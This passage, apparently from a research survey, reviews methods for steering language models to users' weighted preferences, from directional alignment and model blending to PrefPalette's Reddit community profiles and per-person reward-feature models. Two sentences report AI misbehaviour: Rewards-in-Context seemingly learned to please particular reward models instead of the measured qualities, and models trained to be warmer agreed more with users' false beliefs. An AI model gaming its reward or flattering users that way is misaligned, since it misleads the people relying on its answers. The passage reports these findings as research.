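*Arithmetic Control of LLMs for Diverse User Preferences* (2024) introduces Directional Preference Alignment, which puts the weights themselves in the prompt. The weights form a direction, meaning that their squares add up to 1, and they can be negative. A user who wants helpful but short answers can choose 0.8 for helpfulness and −0.6 for verbosity. A response that scores 4 for helpfulness and 3 for verbosity then has a weighted sum of 1.4, while a slightly less helpful but shorter one that scores 3.5 and 1 has a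 weighted sum of 2.2. In training, the model writes several responses for a given direction, a reward model scores them on each attribute, and the model learns from the response with the highest weighted sum. If weights must be positive and add up to 1, as in Rewards-in-Context, users cannot ask for less of an attribute unless the developer reverses its scale.

With weights, the user chooses how much each attribute matters, and training determines how much of each attribute a given prompt allows. This prevents users from requesting impossible attribute levels, but a user who wants a medium-length answer has to set a target for length instead of a weight.

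### One model per attribute, then a blend

Ramé, Couairon and colleagues (2023) proposed the blending approach in *Rewarded Soups*. They start with one language model, make a copy for each attribute, and train each copy with reinforcement learning on that attribute's reward alone. To serve a user with weights w_1 to w_N, they average the copies' parameters, the billions of numbers that determine how each model behaves:

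θ(w) = Σ_i w_i θ_i

Here θ_i is the parameters of the copy trained on attribute i. With weights of 0.7 and 0.3, each parameter in the new model is 70% of the corresponding parameter in the directness model plus 30% of the one in the balance model. The blend needs no further training and runs as a single model. The copies must have the same architecture and starting point.

*Personalized Soups* (Jang, Kim and colleagues, 2023) applied the idea to preferences that users state outright. It covers three choices: simple or expert language, concise or informative answers, and a friendly or unfriendly style. These choices allow eight combinations, but the researchers needed only six models to blend, one per option. With ten such choices, 20 models would cover 1,024 combinations. Vamplew and colleagues cite blending as the kind of innovation that long attribute lists may require.

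The formula averages parameters, but the user's weights apply to attribute scores, so an even blend of two models may not be the best model for someone who weights the two attributes evenly. Yang and colleagues tested this with a version of Llama 2 and pairs of attributes such as harmlessness and helpfulness. Models trained directly on a weighted sum of attribute scores consistently beat the blends, and Rewards-in-Context beat both.

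Tan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Compromise*, found a similar gap with the newer Llama 3.1. At equal weights on helpfulness and harmlessness, the blend averaged 0.29 on the two reward models and Rewards-in-Context averaged 0.66. A separate language model judge gave the blend 6.18 out of 10 and Rewards-in-Context 6.49. Both scored lower than a model trained on only one of the two attributes, which the same judge gave 7.13.

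Tsoi and Dönmez (2026), in *Which Objectives Need a Dial?*, tested blending between models whose weights were closer together. They trained models at helpfulness weights of 0, 0.2, 0.4 and so on, with the remaining weight on harmlessness, and compared two ways of covering the weights in between. Averaging the two neighbouring models gave scores that differed from a directly trained model's by 1.14 points on average, compared with 1.69 for using the nearest existing model. In half of the ten comparisons, they could not detect a difference between the blended and directly trained models, although at a weight of 0.9 the gap in helpfulness was large. Blending seems to work best for filling small gaps between models that already make similar trade-offs.

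### What a weighted sum can miss

Suppose P and Q have a competitor, T, that scores 6 on directness and 5 on balance. T is on the Pareto front, since P is less balanced and Q is less direct. But if w is the weight on directness, the three responses are worth:

- P: 3 + 6w
- Q: 8 − 4w
- T: 5 + w

T beats P only if w is below 0.4, and it beats Q only if w is above 0.6. No weight satisfies both, so a system that maximises the weighted sum will never choose T. Yet T is the natural choice for someone who insists on at least 5 for each attribute. *Which Preferences to Train On?* notes that training on a weighted sum with positive weights leads to "supported" points on the front, which are those that some set of weights can select.

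A model can partly close this gap by varying its answers. If it gives P half the time and Q half the time, its answers average 6.5 on directness and 5.5 on balance, which is better than T on both. Researchers normally plot average scores over many prompts, so the model would appear to have no gap on their charts. But the user would sometimes get a blunt answer and sometimes an indirect one, and never the moderate answer they wanted. Target scores at least make it possible to request T directly.

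Tan and colleagues raise a different objection, about the training process. A change that makes the model more helpful may make it less harmless. When the gain and loss cancel out in the weighted sum, training can stop at an early compromise, even if further training could reach a model that is better on both attributes. Their method reduces the penalty for getting worse on one attribute whenever the others improve enough, and restores it as those improvements run out. It averaged 0.89 in the comparison above, ahead of 0.75 for the best alternative. But their main comparison doesn't include a model trained on a plain weighted sum, so it can't show how much of the gain comes from avoiding early compromises.

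### When changing one attribute changes others

A model that learns from labelled examples also learns which attributes tend to occur together. For example, if a model imitated the HelpSteer2 ratings and a prompt specified only helpfulness, asking for one standard deviation more helpfulness would also make its responses about half a standard deviation more coherent. That side effect is harmless, but asking for more caution could similarly make responses wordier.

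Tsoi and Dönmez tested whether developers can predict which attributes will move together and which need a control. They paired helpfulness with each of seven other attributes. Before steering the models, they measured each pair's conflict rate, which is how often the two attributes favour different responses in the training data. They also measured the correlation between the two scores in responses from the starting model. They then trained a model at each of several weights and checked whether both scores improved.

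| Attribute paired with helpfulness | Correlation | Conflict rate | Weights at which both scores improved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness (HelpSteer) | 0.98 | 3% | all |
| Coherence (HelpSteer) | 0.91 | 7% | all |
| Complexity (HelpSteer) | 0.10 | 20% | 2 of 5 |
| More verbosity (HelpSteer) | −0.16 | 23% | only 0.9 on helpfulness |
| Less verbosity (HelpSteer) | 0.16 | 77% | none |
| Honesty (UltraFeedback) | 0.85 | 18% | none |
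| Instruction following (UltraFeedback) | 0.88 | 16% | none |
| Truthfulness (UltraFeedback) | 0.81 | 19% | none |

The measurements predicted the outcome well for HelpSteer. Even when helpfulness had only a tenth of the weight and correctness had the rest, helpfulness rose from 0.621 to 0.702. Tsoi and Dönmez conclude that a control for two such attributes would offer users a false choice. Verbosity is different because raters usually found the longer response more helpful, so a user who wants short answers has to give up some helpfulness. The two rows for verbosity mirror each other because they count the same pairs of responses in opposite directions.

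The measurements did not predict the results for UltraFeedback. They had suggested that honesty, instruction following and truthfulness were compatible with helpfulness, but every steered model scored worse on these attributes than the starting model did. The steered models also wrote much more, up to about 970 words per answer, and over 95% of the answers repeated at least one four-word phrase. When Tsoi and Dönmez regenerated the answers with a penalty for repetition, average length fell by 59% and the attribute scores rose by 0.10 to 0.15. On HelpSteer, the same penalty nearly halved the length but barely changed the scores.

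Much of the apparent conflict between honesty and helpfulness therefore came from unrequested length and repetition. It is less clear whether the new answers were better, because ArmoRM scored both versions and may simply give repetitive answers lower scores. Tsoi and Dönmez also did each training run only once, on older models with 7 billion parameters. Newer models may produce less repetition, but the check is easy, and without it a developer could give users a control for a trade-off that doesn't exist.

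### Which weights to practise on

A model that reads weights from its prompt must be trained on sample weights, and the choice of samples affects the range of trade-offs it can make. *Which Preferences to Train On?* reports that training mostly on near-equal weights worked for harmlessness and helpfulness, but left the model with a narrow range of trade-offs between humour and helpfulness. Training on lopsided weights restored that range. Developers cannot easily tell in advance which kind of weights a new pair of attributes will need.

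The paper's method, MAESTRO, adjusts which weights it trains on as training proceeds. It states the weights in plain words at the start of the prompt, such as "Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful", and uses reinforcement learning on the weighted sum of the attribute scores. At intervals it measures how well the model does at different weights, then trains more on those where the model does worst. For this step it ranks responses within each batch, so that an attribute with large raw scores doesn't dominate.

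In one example, a user asks which animals they can hunt for fun. With all the weight on helpfulness, the model lists deer, ducks, elk and others. With equal weight on helpfulness and harmlessness, it gives a similar list and adds advice about local laws and licences. With all the weight on harmlessness, it refuses to answer.

Training took little computing time. The table gives the GPU hours that two papers report for models of about the same size.

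| Method | Yang and colleagues (2024) | *Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| A separate model for each set of weights | 1,477 (5 models) | 102 (11 models) |
| Rewarded Soups | 623 | 18.5 |
| Rewards-in-Context | 153 | 20.1 |
| MAESTRO | – | 9.0 |

The columns differ so much that times are comparable only within a column. In 2024, Rewards-in-Context took a quarter as long as Rewarded Soups, but in 2026 it took slightly longer. MAESTRO took about as long as training one model for one set of weights, which averaged 9.3 hours.

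MAESTRO matched or beat the separately trained models on most of the trade-offs tested. When the researchers trained it on one pair of attributes and then changed only the prompt to name another pair, it covered a range of trade-offs four to five times as wide as the untrained model did with the same prompts. They also rescored all the methods' responses for harmlessness and helpfulness with reward models not used in training. MAESTRO stayed ahead, but Rewards-in-Context did far worse than before. Rewards-in-Context had apparently learned to score well with particular reward models instead of learning the qualities they were meant to measure, so its good results in 2024 should be treated with some caution.

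These experiments cover at most three attributes, so they don't show that a model would follow all 19 percentages if a prompt listed them.

### How few models are enough

A provider may not need a model for every possible set of weights. Suppose response R, which scores 6.5 on both attributes, is available alongside P and Q. P is the best of the three if directness has more than 58% of the weight, Q is the best if it has less than 37.5%, and R is the best in between. Three responses are then enough to serve every user as well as possible, as long as each user's preferences are a weighted sum of those two scores.

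Kim, Moondra and colleagues (2026), in *Many Preferences, Few Policies*, apply this reasoning to whole models. They define a portfolio as a set of models that contains, for every set of weights w, at least one model that meets this condition:

J_w(model) ≥ (1 − ε) · opt_w − δ

J_w is the model's average weighted score, usually minus a penalty for differing from the original model. opt_w is the best score any model could get at those weights, and ε and δ are the relative and absolute shortfalls the provider will accept.

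Their algorithm, PALM, lays out a grid of weights but trains a new model only where it cannot show that an existing one is good enough. It can often show this without training, because the best possible score at a midpoint never exceeds the average of the best possible scores at the two ends. Suppose the best possible score is 9 with all the weight on directness and 8 with all the weight on balance. Then no model can score above 8.5 at equal weights, so an existing model that scores 8.4 there is already close to the best. At the end, PALM removes redundant models.

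The table shows the largest portfolio that Kim and colleagues report for each task.

| Task | Attributes | Sets of weights on the grid | Sets tried | Models kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths problems | 2 | 13 | 6–13 | 3 |
| Safety | 2 | 25 | 8 | 4 |
| Helpful assistant | 3 | 61 | 14 | 6 |
| HelpSteer | 4 | 14,911 | 11–12 | 5 |

On two of the tasks, the "models" are settings for combining existing models as they generate text, and PALM works the same way. Its portfolios generally came closer to the best possible scores than portfolios of the same size with evenly spaced or random weights. The mathematical guarantee on portfolio size is much looser. For d attributes and tolerances μ and α, the size is at most d · (2 + (6/μ) · ln(1/α))^(d−1). With two attributes, μ = 0.1 and α = 0.01, this limit is more than 500 models, so the evidence for small portfolios comes from the experiments.

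For the HelpSteer task, Kim and colleagues picked four of ArmoRM's 19 attributes that overlapped little with one another and built portfolios on them. They found only a moderate loss when they tested the portfolios with random weights on all 19. This is encouraging for long lists, but random weights tend to be spread across many attributes. If the researchers drew them uniformly, fewer than one set in 10,000 would have put more than half the weight on any single attribute. The test is therefore weak evidence about how the portfolios would serve a group with one overriding concern, particularly if that concern is among the 15 attributes left out.

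Kim and colleagues' results also show that weights can be a poor guide to behaviour. When asked whether it is wrong to kill rabbits for fun, a model with equal weights on its two safety rewards gave nearly the same answer as a model with all its weight on one of them. Weights of about 0.70 and 0.30 produced a clearly different answer. A user who considers helpfulness three times as important as harmlessness may therefore not like what weights of 0.75 and 0.25 produce, so they suggest letting people choose from a portfolio after seeing examples.

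### The cost of training on one set of weights

Developers could also train a model for the average user and adjust its responses afterwards. Gans (2026) proves in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* that this can give some users worse responses. Training multiplies a response's probability by e^(βr), where r is the response's weighted score and β is the strength of training. If two sets of weights have different best responses, strong enough training on one set makes the model worse for users with the other set than a system that learns the user's weights first and then picks the best response.

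Suppose a model starts by giving P and Q equally often, and its developer trains it for the group that gives directness a weight of 0.7. That group values P at 7.2 and Q at 5.2, while the group with the reversed weights values them at 4.8 and 6.8.

| Strength of training (β) | How often the model gives Q | Average value, directness group | Average value, balance group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 6.20 | 5.80 |
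| 1 | 12% | 6.96 | 5.04 |
| 2 | 2% | 7.16 | 4.84 |

The balance group would get 6.8 from a system that always gave it Q, but it ends up worse off than before training. Reranking the trained model's responses helps less as β grows, because the model so rarely writes Q.

Gans instead proposes keeping the original model, generating many candidate responses, and using the user's weights to select one. In the proof, this system always finds the best response the model could write. In practice, if one in every 100 responses is good, a developer would need about 300 candidates to have a 95% chance of seeing a good one. Gans accepts that training the preferences into the model can be better when generating candidates is slow or expensive, or when everyone shares the same stable goal. When a developer has to choose one set of weights, Gans recommends weaker training.

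The proof compares using one fixed set of weights with choosing among candidate responses afterwards, so it isn't evidence against models like MAESTRO, which train on many sets of weights and learn to infer from the prompt which set applies. If anything, it supports using them, since they can give each group a good response without generating hundreds of candidates.

### Simulated weights and real users

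None of these studies measured the weights of a real group, steered a model to match them, and asked the group whether it preferred the result. Dong and colleagues' volunteers ranked the overall quality of a model with fixed settings. Yang and colleagues moved the weight from 0 to 1 in steps, as did the MAESTRO experiments, and Kim and colleagues drew weights at random. Reward models provided nearly all the scores. There is fairly good evidence that a model can move along a trade-off between two or three attributes, and the 2026 methods do this more efficiently and reliably than those of 2023. It is still unknown whether this brings a model closer to what a particular group wants, which is the test Wu and Bodhwani propose.

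Consumer products already let people adjust some attributes. Anthropic added preset styles such as concise and formal to Claude in November 2024. A year later OpenAI gave ChatGPT presets that include professional, candid and quirky, and in December 2025 it added separate settings for warmth, enthusiasm, emoji, and headers and lists. Users can set each to more, less or default. These options are relative to the model's normal behavior, so they are neither weights nor target scores. The settings cover presentation but not caution or political balance, where the choice would be more contentious.

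Even changing a model's tone can make it less accurate. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025) trained five language models to be warmer and found that their error rates on factual questions, medical questions and similar tasks rose by 10 to 30 percentage points. The warmer models were also more likely to agree with users' false beliefs, especially when users said they were sad. A product setting that only adds an instruction to the prompt might do less harm than retraining. But users who ask for more warmth are unlikely to expect less accuracy, and they have no control that would let them add warmth without losing accuracy.

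## PrefPalette: do 45 online communities weight the same attributes differently?

The tests of steerable models used weights that researchers chose or drew at random. In *PrefPalette*, Li, Sclar and colleagues (2025) tried to learn the weights of real groups, using 45 communities on Reddit. Each community, or subreddit, has its own topic and customs, and its members vote comments up or down. PrefPalette is a reward model that reads a post and two of its comments and predicts which comment got the higher net score (upvotes minus downvotes).

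Li and colleagues chose votes over paid ratings because people who are asked what they prefer may give the answer that sounds respectable. Someone might tell a researcher they prefer nature documentaries, then upvote a comment recommending a reality show.

### Nineteen attributes, learned from rewritten comments

Nine of PrefPalette's 19 attributes describe style and conduct: formality, verbosity, directness, assertiveness, supportiveness, politeness, sarcasm, humour and empathy. The other ten are the basic values in the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory, which he tested in surveys across many countries.

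| Schwartz value | What a person who holds it seeks |
|---|---|
| Self-direction | independent thought and action |
| Stimulation | novelty and excitement |
| Hedonism | pleasure |
| Achievement | success by society's standards |
| Power | status and control over others |
| Security | safety and stability |
| Conformity | not upsetting others or breaking rules |
| Tradition | respect for custom and religion |
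| Benevolence | the welfare of people close to them |
| Universalism | the welfare of all people and of nature |

This list has a stronger basis in research than ArmoRM's, but Schwartz meant it to describe people's goals in life, and it is hard to judge how much security or tradition a two-line joke expresses.

Nobody had rated Reddit comments on all these attributes, so Li and colleagues made training data by rewriting comments. For each attribute, they took 100 comments from each of 680 communities and had a large language model, Llama 3 405B, write five versions of each, ranging from very little of the attribute to a great deal. The versions were meant to differ only in that attribute. Five versions make ten pairs, so each attribute had 680,000 pairs, each labeled by which version was written to show more of the attribute. The researchers then trained a small model on each attribute's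 pairs, using the standard Bradley–Terry loss. On new pairs, all 19 models picked the correct version at least 98% of the time.

That figure shows that the predictors recognise Llama's rewrites, but a rewrite may change more than one attribute. In the example that Li and colleagues print, the least supportive version of a comment is a 57-word rant that is also ruder than the other two versions. The middle version has 18 words and the most supportive has 49. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) found the same problem in *RATE* when they used rewrites to test reward models. GPT-4o nearly always corrected typos, whichever attribute they had asked it to change. They therefore rewrite each response twice, first to change the attribute and then to change it back, and compare the two rewrites, so that changes the model always makes cancel out.

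PrefPalette's pairs already have this advantage, since both versions are rewrites. However, the side effects cancel only if they don't depend on the direction of the rewrite. If Llama adds politeness whenever it adds support, the supportiveness predictor will partly measure politeness. Li and colleagues acknowledge that they did not directly validate the learned attributes with human ratings.

### How the attributes enter the prediction

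PrefPalette combines the predictors using attention, a mechanism by which a neural network decides how much each of several inputs counts in a given case. Leaving out a constant, the score for comment y on post x is:

R(x,y) = u · h(x,y) + γ Σ_k α_k (u · h_k)

The first term is an ordinary reward model, which turns the text into a list of numbers h(x,y) and multiplies them by learned coefficients u. The second term adds the attributes. Here h_k is the list of numbers inside the predictor for attribute k, γ sets how much the attributes count overall, and α_k is the attention weight:

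α_k = exp(e_k) / Σ_j exp(e_j)

A small network computes each e_k from h(x,y) and h_k. The 19 weights are positive, add up to 1, and can change with every post and comment.

This resembles a weighted sum of attribute scores, with two differences. The first term can learn any preference directly from the text, so the attributes don't have to account for the whole judgment. Also, u · h_k takes the place of the predictor's own score for the attribute, and it can draw on anything else the predictor has encoded about the comment.

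During training, the researchers switched off the attribute term more and more often, up to 80% of the time, so that the model would learn to work without it. In use, the model can run on the first term alone, which takes less compute, but then there are no attribute weights to inspect or adjust.

The communities share attribute predictors, but Li and colleagues don't say explicitly whether they also share one preference model. *ValueScope* (Park, Li and colleagues, 2024), the earlier study whose data procedure PrefPalette follows, trained a separate preference model for each community. PrefPalette's training schedule suggests a shared one. Its 100,000 steps of 128 pairs total 12.8 million pairs. That is about three passes through the combined data from 45 communities with up to 100,000 pairs each, and the reported results come after three passes. Training on a single community for that many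 steps would take at least 128 passes.

If the model is shared, it has to infer the community from the text, because the formula has no input for it. As with ArmoRM's gate, this can work if the groups ask different questions, and Reddit communities mostly do. It would work poorly for r/askscience and its parody r/shittyaskscience, where similar questions call for very different answers. *ComPO* (Kumar, Park and colleagues, 2025) avoided this problem by giving a language model the subreddit's name during training. The name improved the model's performance substantially, and random names made it significantly worse.

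### What the attributes add to accuracy

The table shows how often each model picked the comment with the higher score, averaged over the 45 communities. Guessing would get 50%.

| Model | Comments from 2022 | Comments from January 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, prompted | 57.9% | – |
| Dialog-RPT: text only | 80.9% | 56.2% |
| ValueScope: text and time of posting | 83.7% | 68.0% |
| PrefPalette-Score: adds attribute scores to the text | 84.0% | 68.0% |
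| PrefPalette | 84.9% | 69.3% |

The abstract of *PrefPalette* reports a 46.6% improvement over GPT-4o, which is the relative difference between accuracies of 84.9% and 57.9%. Unlike the other models, GPT-4o had not been trained on the communities' votes, so most of the gap comes from that training. The attributes add 1.2 points to the best model without them. That is more than the variation between training runs, but adding the time of posting to the text had already gained 2.8 points. The best model without attributes achieves 97% of PrefPalette's improvement over guessing, which would get 50%.

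PrefPalette-Score, which Li and colleagues compare to ArmoRM, gains only 0.3 points from the attribute scores. The other 0.9 points come from replacing these scores with the predictors' internal numbers. Some of that gain may come from having 19 more networks process the comment, rather than from the named attributes. A comparison with 19 networks trained on something irrelevant would help to settle this, but the study doesn't include one.

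Norms and values are about equally useful on average. The nine norms alone raise average accuracy from 83.7% to 84.5%, and the ten values alone raise it to 84.4%. Using both adds less than the sum of the two gains, so they partly overlap. The gains vary widely between communities. In r/humor, the norms raise accuracy from 87.3% to 91.8%, but the values raise it only to 88.6%. In r/Conservative, either set adds 0.9 points, and using both adds nothing further. In r/destiny2, a video game forum, accuracy is slightly lower with all 19 attributes (72.9%) than with the values alone (73.5%).

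All the trained models did much worse on comments from January 2023, just after their training period. PrefPalette's accuracy fell by 15.6 points and ValueScope's fell by almost the same amount. PrefPalette kept its small lead, but the attributes did little to prevent the drop. Community norms seldom change that much in a month, so some of the accuracy on the 2022 comments probably depended on details of that year's data, such as popular topics.

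*VASTU* (Goyal, Zhan and colleagues, 2026), a newer study, also finds that a model can learn most of what communities reward without community labels. It collected 75,000 comments from 15 subreddits and trained models to separate those with very high scores from those with ordinary or low ones. It measured how often a model ranked a very high-scoring comment above one of the others, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The best network reached 0.74 with a separate copy trained for each community and 0.73 with one copy trained on all of them. Separate training mattered more for a simple linear model (0.69 against 0.65), so a larger network can apparently make up for much of the missing information about communities.

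Prompted models did poorly there too. GPT-4o reached at most 0.62, even when given the community's description and the comment being replied to, and GPT-5-mini did worse. With plain prompts, such models rejected over 80% of the comments communities had rated highly. In the errors the researchers examined, GPT-4o often treated short jokes and casual swearing as signs of low effort. Models released since then may do better, but a general idea of quality is a poor guide to what a particular community likes.

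### What the community profiles show

To describe a community, Li and colleagues average each attribute's attention weight over its comments. These are some of the profiles.

| Community | Highest weights | Lowest weights |
|---|---|---|
| r/AskHistorians | verbosity, stimulation | security, power |
| r/MaliciousCompliance | sarcasm, directness | assertiveness, power |
| r/RoastMe | directness, sarcasm | achievement, security |
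| r/femalefashionadvice | hedonism, tradition | sarcasm, power |
| r/dataisbeautiful | stimulation, empathy | security, achievement |
| r/2meirl4meirl | tradition, humour | formality, assertiveness |

Several of these weights are easy to explain. r/AskHistorians demands thorough answers, and r/MaliciousCompliance collects stories of people who follow a foolish order exactly. Supportiveness has its greatest weight in r/raisedbynarcissists, a support group. The weights on empathy in a forum for charts and tradition in one for gloomy memes are harder to explain.

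Li and colleagues take a high weight to mean that the community values the attribute, but attention weights are never negative, so they can't distinguish valuing an attribute from disliking it. Whether sarcasm raises or lowers a comment's score depends on the sign of u · h_k, which the profiles leave out. If the communities share u, that sign is the same for a given comment in every community, so the first term, not the attribute term, would have to reward the comment's sarcasm in one community and punish it in another. An attribute with a large weight can also have no effect on which comment in a pair wins, for example if it adds 0.4 to both scores.

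Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau (2024), in *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability*, similarly show that a small text classifier can give a word a high attention weight even though later steps remove its influence. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, found that very different attention weights could produce the same predictions. Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, replied that this didn't prove the weights useless, and proposed ways to check them. Two of their checks would suit PrefPalette well: comparing it with a model that weights everything equally, and testing whether the weights stay the same when training starts from different random numbers. Li and colleagues trained with three random starting points but report only how accuracy varied, so it's unclear whether r/AskHistorians would get the same profile each time.

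The researchers checked some profiles against people's ratings. Four annotators compared 100 pairs of r/AskHistorians comments for each of three attributes. Stimulation, which had a high weight, correlated with the community's scores at 0.10. Security and power, which had low weights, correlated at −0.04 and −0.06. The researchers measured verbosity by counting characters. It correlated with scores at 0.12 in r/AskHistorians and at −0.06 in r/HighQualityGifs, where the model gave it little weight.

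The pattern is in the expected direction, but a correlation of 0.12 accounts for only 1.4% of the variation in scores. The margin of error on each correlation is about ±0.2, so human ratings of 100 pairs are too few to reliably distinguish stimulation from power.

It is also easy to find a plausible explanation in these weights. Li and colleagues write that the model emphasised empathy and supportiveness in an example from r/confession, but the top attributes they list for that example are stimulation, directness and hedonism. They list the same three attributes, with identical numbers, for another r/confession example, which the model got wrong.

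Methods that show whether an attribute raises or lowers approval give better evidence that communities differ. *ValueScope* rewrites a comment to have more or less of an attribute, then uses the community's own model to predict how its score would change. In the political communities studied, predicted approval stayed about level from formal to neutral comments and fell steeply as they became more casual. r/askscience favoured supportive and serious comments, while support mattered less in its parody. Goyal, Zhan and colleagues also found that the same features of language predicted approval in some types of community and disapproval in others. The attributes therefore describe real differences, but a single fixed weight for formality would miss that approval fell steeply only as comments went from neutral to casual.

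These results don't show that the communities differ only in their weights. Each community votes on different comments, and PrefPalette uses the same attribute predictors for all of them. If members of r/RoastMe and r/raisedbynarcissists disagreed about whether a given joke was supportive, the study could not detect it.

### Popularity, explanation and echo chambers

Upvotes are an imperfect measure of what a community values, because early or prominent comments get more of them and people tend to upvote what others have upvoted. Researchers often use them as a measure anyway. *Uncovering the Internet's Hidden Values* (Goyal, Lambert and colleagues, 2026), for example, does so with 16,000 popular comments. Adding the time of posting improved PrefPalette's predictions, which shows that what it predicts depends on more than the comment itself.

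Net scores also hide disagreement within a community. Lin and Wei (2026) point out in *CommunityBench* that 10 upvotes and 5 downvotes give the same score as 100 and 95. Two thirds of voters approve of the first comment, while voters on the second split 51 to 49. A model trained on net scores cannot distinguish these cases, so within each community it repeats the problem of pooled training.

Li and colleagues argue for attributes mainly because they help explain preferences. A community's moderators can't learn much from a single score, but they can question a list of named attributes. Explanation is a reasonable aim even if accuracy barely improves, but it requires weights that reflect what the community values. The researchers caution that people may mistake the learned attributes for objective truths.

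The PrefPalette paper also warns that a model that predicts approval well could strengthen echo chambers, spread misinformation or help political advertisers manipulate people. It notes that upvotes may show what is popular in a community rather than what is desirable, and suggests filtering the model so that it follows only preferences flagged as socially helpful. Somebody would have to decide which preferences qualify, and an outsider could easily get this wrong for r/RoastMe, where members post photographs of themselves and ask strangers to insult them.

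## Reward-feature models: attributes learned from data and weights learned per person

PrefPalette uses a fixed list of attributes, and its weights don't depend on who is reading. The reward-feature model, which Barreto and colleagues developed at Google DeepMind, instead learns the attributes from people's choices and learns separate weights for each person. Nobody has to write an attribute list or explain why they prefer a response, but the learned attributes have no names.

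### Fitting one person's weights

The model uses the familiar weighted sum, with a person h in place of the group:

r_h(x,y) = Σ_k w_hk φ_k(x,y)

Here φ_k(x,y) is the score of response y on learned attribute k, which Barreto and colleagues call a reward feature. These scores are the same for everyone. To learn them, the training data must include a code showing which choices came from the same rater, information that pooled training discards. Training adjusts the shared scores and each rater's weights together until they predict the raters' choices as well as possible.

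For a new person, the scores stay fixed and only the weights change. The Bradley–Terry formula becomes:

P(h picks y over y′) = σ(Σ_k w_hk [φ_k(x,y) − φ_k(x,y′)])

The differences in brackets are known numbers, and the person chooses one of two responses. Finding the weights that best predict these choices is therefore logistic regression, a very common statistical method. The loss is convex, so the fitting cannot get stuck at a solution that is only locally best. With 32 attributes, there are only 32 weights to learn for each person.

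If weights are positive and add up to 1, a person who picks the earlier response P (9 on directness, 3 on balance) over Q (4 and 8) must give directness a weight above 0.5. If they also pick R (6.5 on both) over P, that weight must be below 0.583. These two answers narrow the weight to a small range, provided the person answers consistently. But someone with a weight of 0.54 values P at 6.24 and R at 6.5, so under Bradley–Terry they would pick P over R about 44% of the time. People answer least reliably on the questions that best separate similar weights.

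### Why more answers cannot replace more raters

Barreto and colleagues prove a limit on how far a model's error on its training data can differ from its error across the whole population. With m raters who each give n answers, the main part of the limit is proportional to:

√((V_within / n + V_between) / m)

V_within measures how much the model's error varies among one person's answers, and V_between measures how much its average error varies from person to person. More answers per rater shrink only the first term, because the raters may not resemble everyone else, however many answers each one gives. More raters shrink both terms, but halving the limit takes four times as many raters.

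Suppose V_within is 0.09, V_between is 0.01, and a developer can afford 10,000 answers. With 100 answers from each of 100 raters, the limit is about 3.3 times as large as with one answer from each of 10,000 raters. The formula always gives the smallest limit for one answer per rater, but a developer shouldn't take that literally for this model, because if every rater has their own weights and gives only one answer, those weights can fit almost any choice and the data would hardly constrain the shared attributes.

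### What the model predicts from ten answers

Barreto and colleagues simulated users so that they could control how much the users disagreed. They computed 13 properties of each response, such as its length, its share of adverbs and how often neighbouring words alliterate. Each simulated user liked or disliked each property, which allows 8,192 different users, and always chose the response with the better total across those likes and dislikes. In the main experiments, users had a 70% chance of liking any given property. The model learned from 60 simulated raters without seeing the 13 properties, then had to predict the choices of 500 new users.

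| Answers from each new user | Choices predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| 1 | 54.8% |
| 3 | 57.5% |
| 5 | 58.9% |
| 10 | 70.5% |
| 30 | 76.6% |
| 90 | 79.0% |

A pooled model got 62.6%, so a user who had given only five answers would have been better off with it. A sensible system would start everyone on average weights and adjust them for each person as answers arrive.

The number of answers needed depends on how varied people are. One choice between two responses carries at most one bit of information, and identifying one of these simulated users takes about 11.5 bits on average, so no method could identify a typical user from much fewer than 12 answers. Predicting most of a user's choices takes fewer answers.

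The researchers also gave other methods ten answers per user. One kept the pooled model's internal features and fitted a new final layer for each person. It scored 62.9%, barely better than no personalisation, and Barreto and colleagues conclude that features learned without distinguishing between raters miss what they disagree about. If so, ArmoRM would have the same weakness, because its scores all rest on a network trained on pooled preferences. However, each new final layer had 1,024 coefficients to learn from ten answers, compared with 32 weights for the reward-feature model, so the features may not be the only reason for the poor result. A more flexible nonlinear method did worse, at 55.4% or less.

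Another option is in-context personalisation, which puts a user's past choices in a language model's prompt. With ten choices in the prompt, Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o predicted the next choice about as well as chance. Barreto and colleagues suspect that the models ignored the examples and relied on their own judgments of quality. A second test, with a simulated user who always preferred the response GPT-4 had rated more helpful, fits this explanation: Gemini was right 63.4% of the time with no examples and 62.0% with ten. But the first test involved choosing answers by their alliteration, which few people do, and both models date from 2024, so these results are weak evidence of how well a current model could infer an ordinary person's tastes.

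Fitted weights can also be used to choose which response a user sees. The researchers used each model to pick the best of up to 40 candidate responses per prompt, the approach Gans recommends. The reward-feature model's picks suited users better than the pooled model's, and the gap grew with the number of candidates.

In a more realistic test, existing reward models served as simulated users, eight on one dataset and ten on another. Each had been trained on real people's preferences but merged many people into one score. Barreto and colleagues kept only the examples on which at least three models disagreed with the majority. They trained on all the models except one, then used 50 answers from the remaining one to fit its weights. The reward-feature model matched or clearly beat the pooled model in most cases. Barreto and colleagues expect a larger advantage with real individuals, because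 merging people's preferences smooths out their differences. That is plausible, but real individuals also contradict themselves, which the simulated users never did.

### PAL and LoRe

*PAL* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses the same map and the same few prototypes for everyone. The map places similar responses close together, and the prototypes are typical preferences. PAL represents each person's preference as a blend of the prototypes, with weights that cannot be negative and add up to 1. In one version of PAL, the blend gives an ideal point, and the person prefers whichever response is closer to it. An ideal point, like a target score, can represent someone who wants a medium-length answer.

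PAL needed ten answers from each new user to predict 91.6% of their choices between summaries of Reddit posts, close to its 92.8% for users in its training data. An earlier personalised method got 91.0% for users it had trained on but only 55.3% for new ones. However, the dataset had just two kinds of user, a majority who preferred longer summaries and a minority who preferred shorter ones. Telling them apart takes at most one bit of information, so this test was much easier than the one with 13 properties.

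*LoRe* (Bose, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) uses nearly the same design as the reward-feature model and calls it low-rank reward modelling. People share a small set of reward functions, and each person has their own weights on them, which again must be non-negative and add up to 1. Barreto and colleagues point out that this constraint is slightly restrictive. If some people like humour and others dislike it, *LoRe* needs one function that rewards humour and another that penalises it, whereas the reward-feature model can use a single attribute with positive or negative weights. *LoRe* reports better predictions for new users than earlier methods "with minimal data". Freedman (2026), in *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment*, cites a third version of this design that inferred a person's weights from as few as ten comparisons.

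### Refitting the weights as values change

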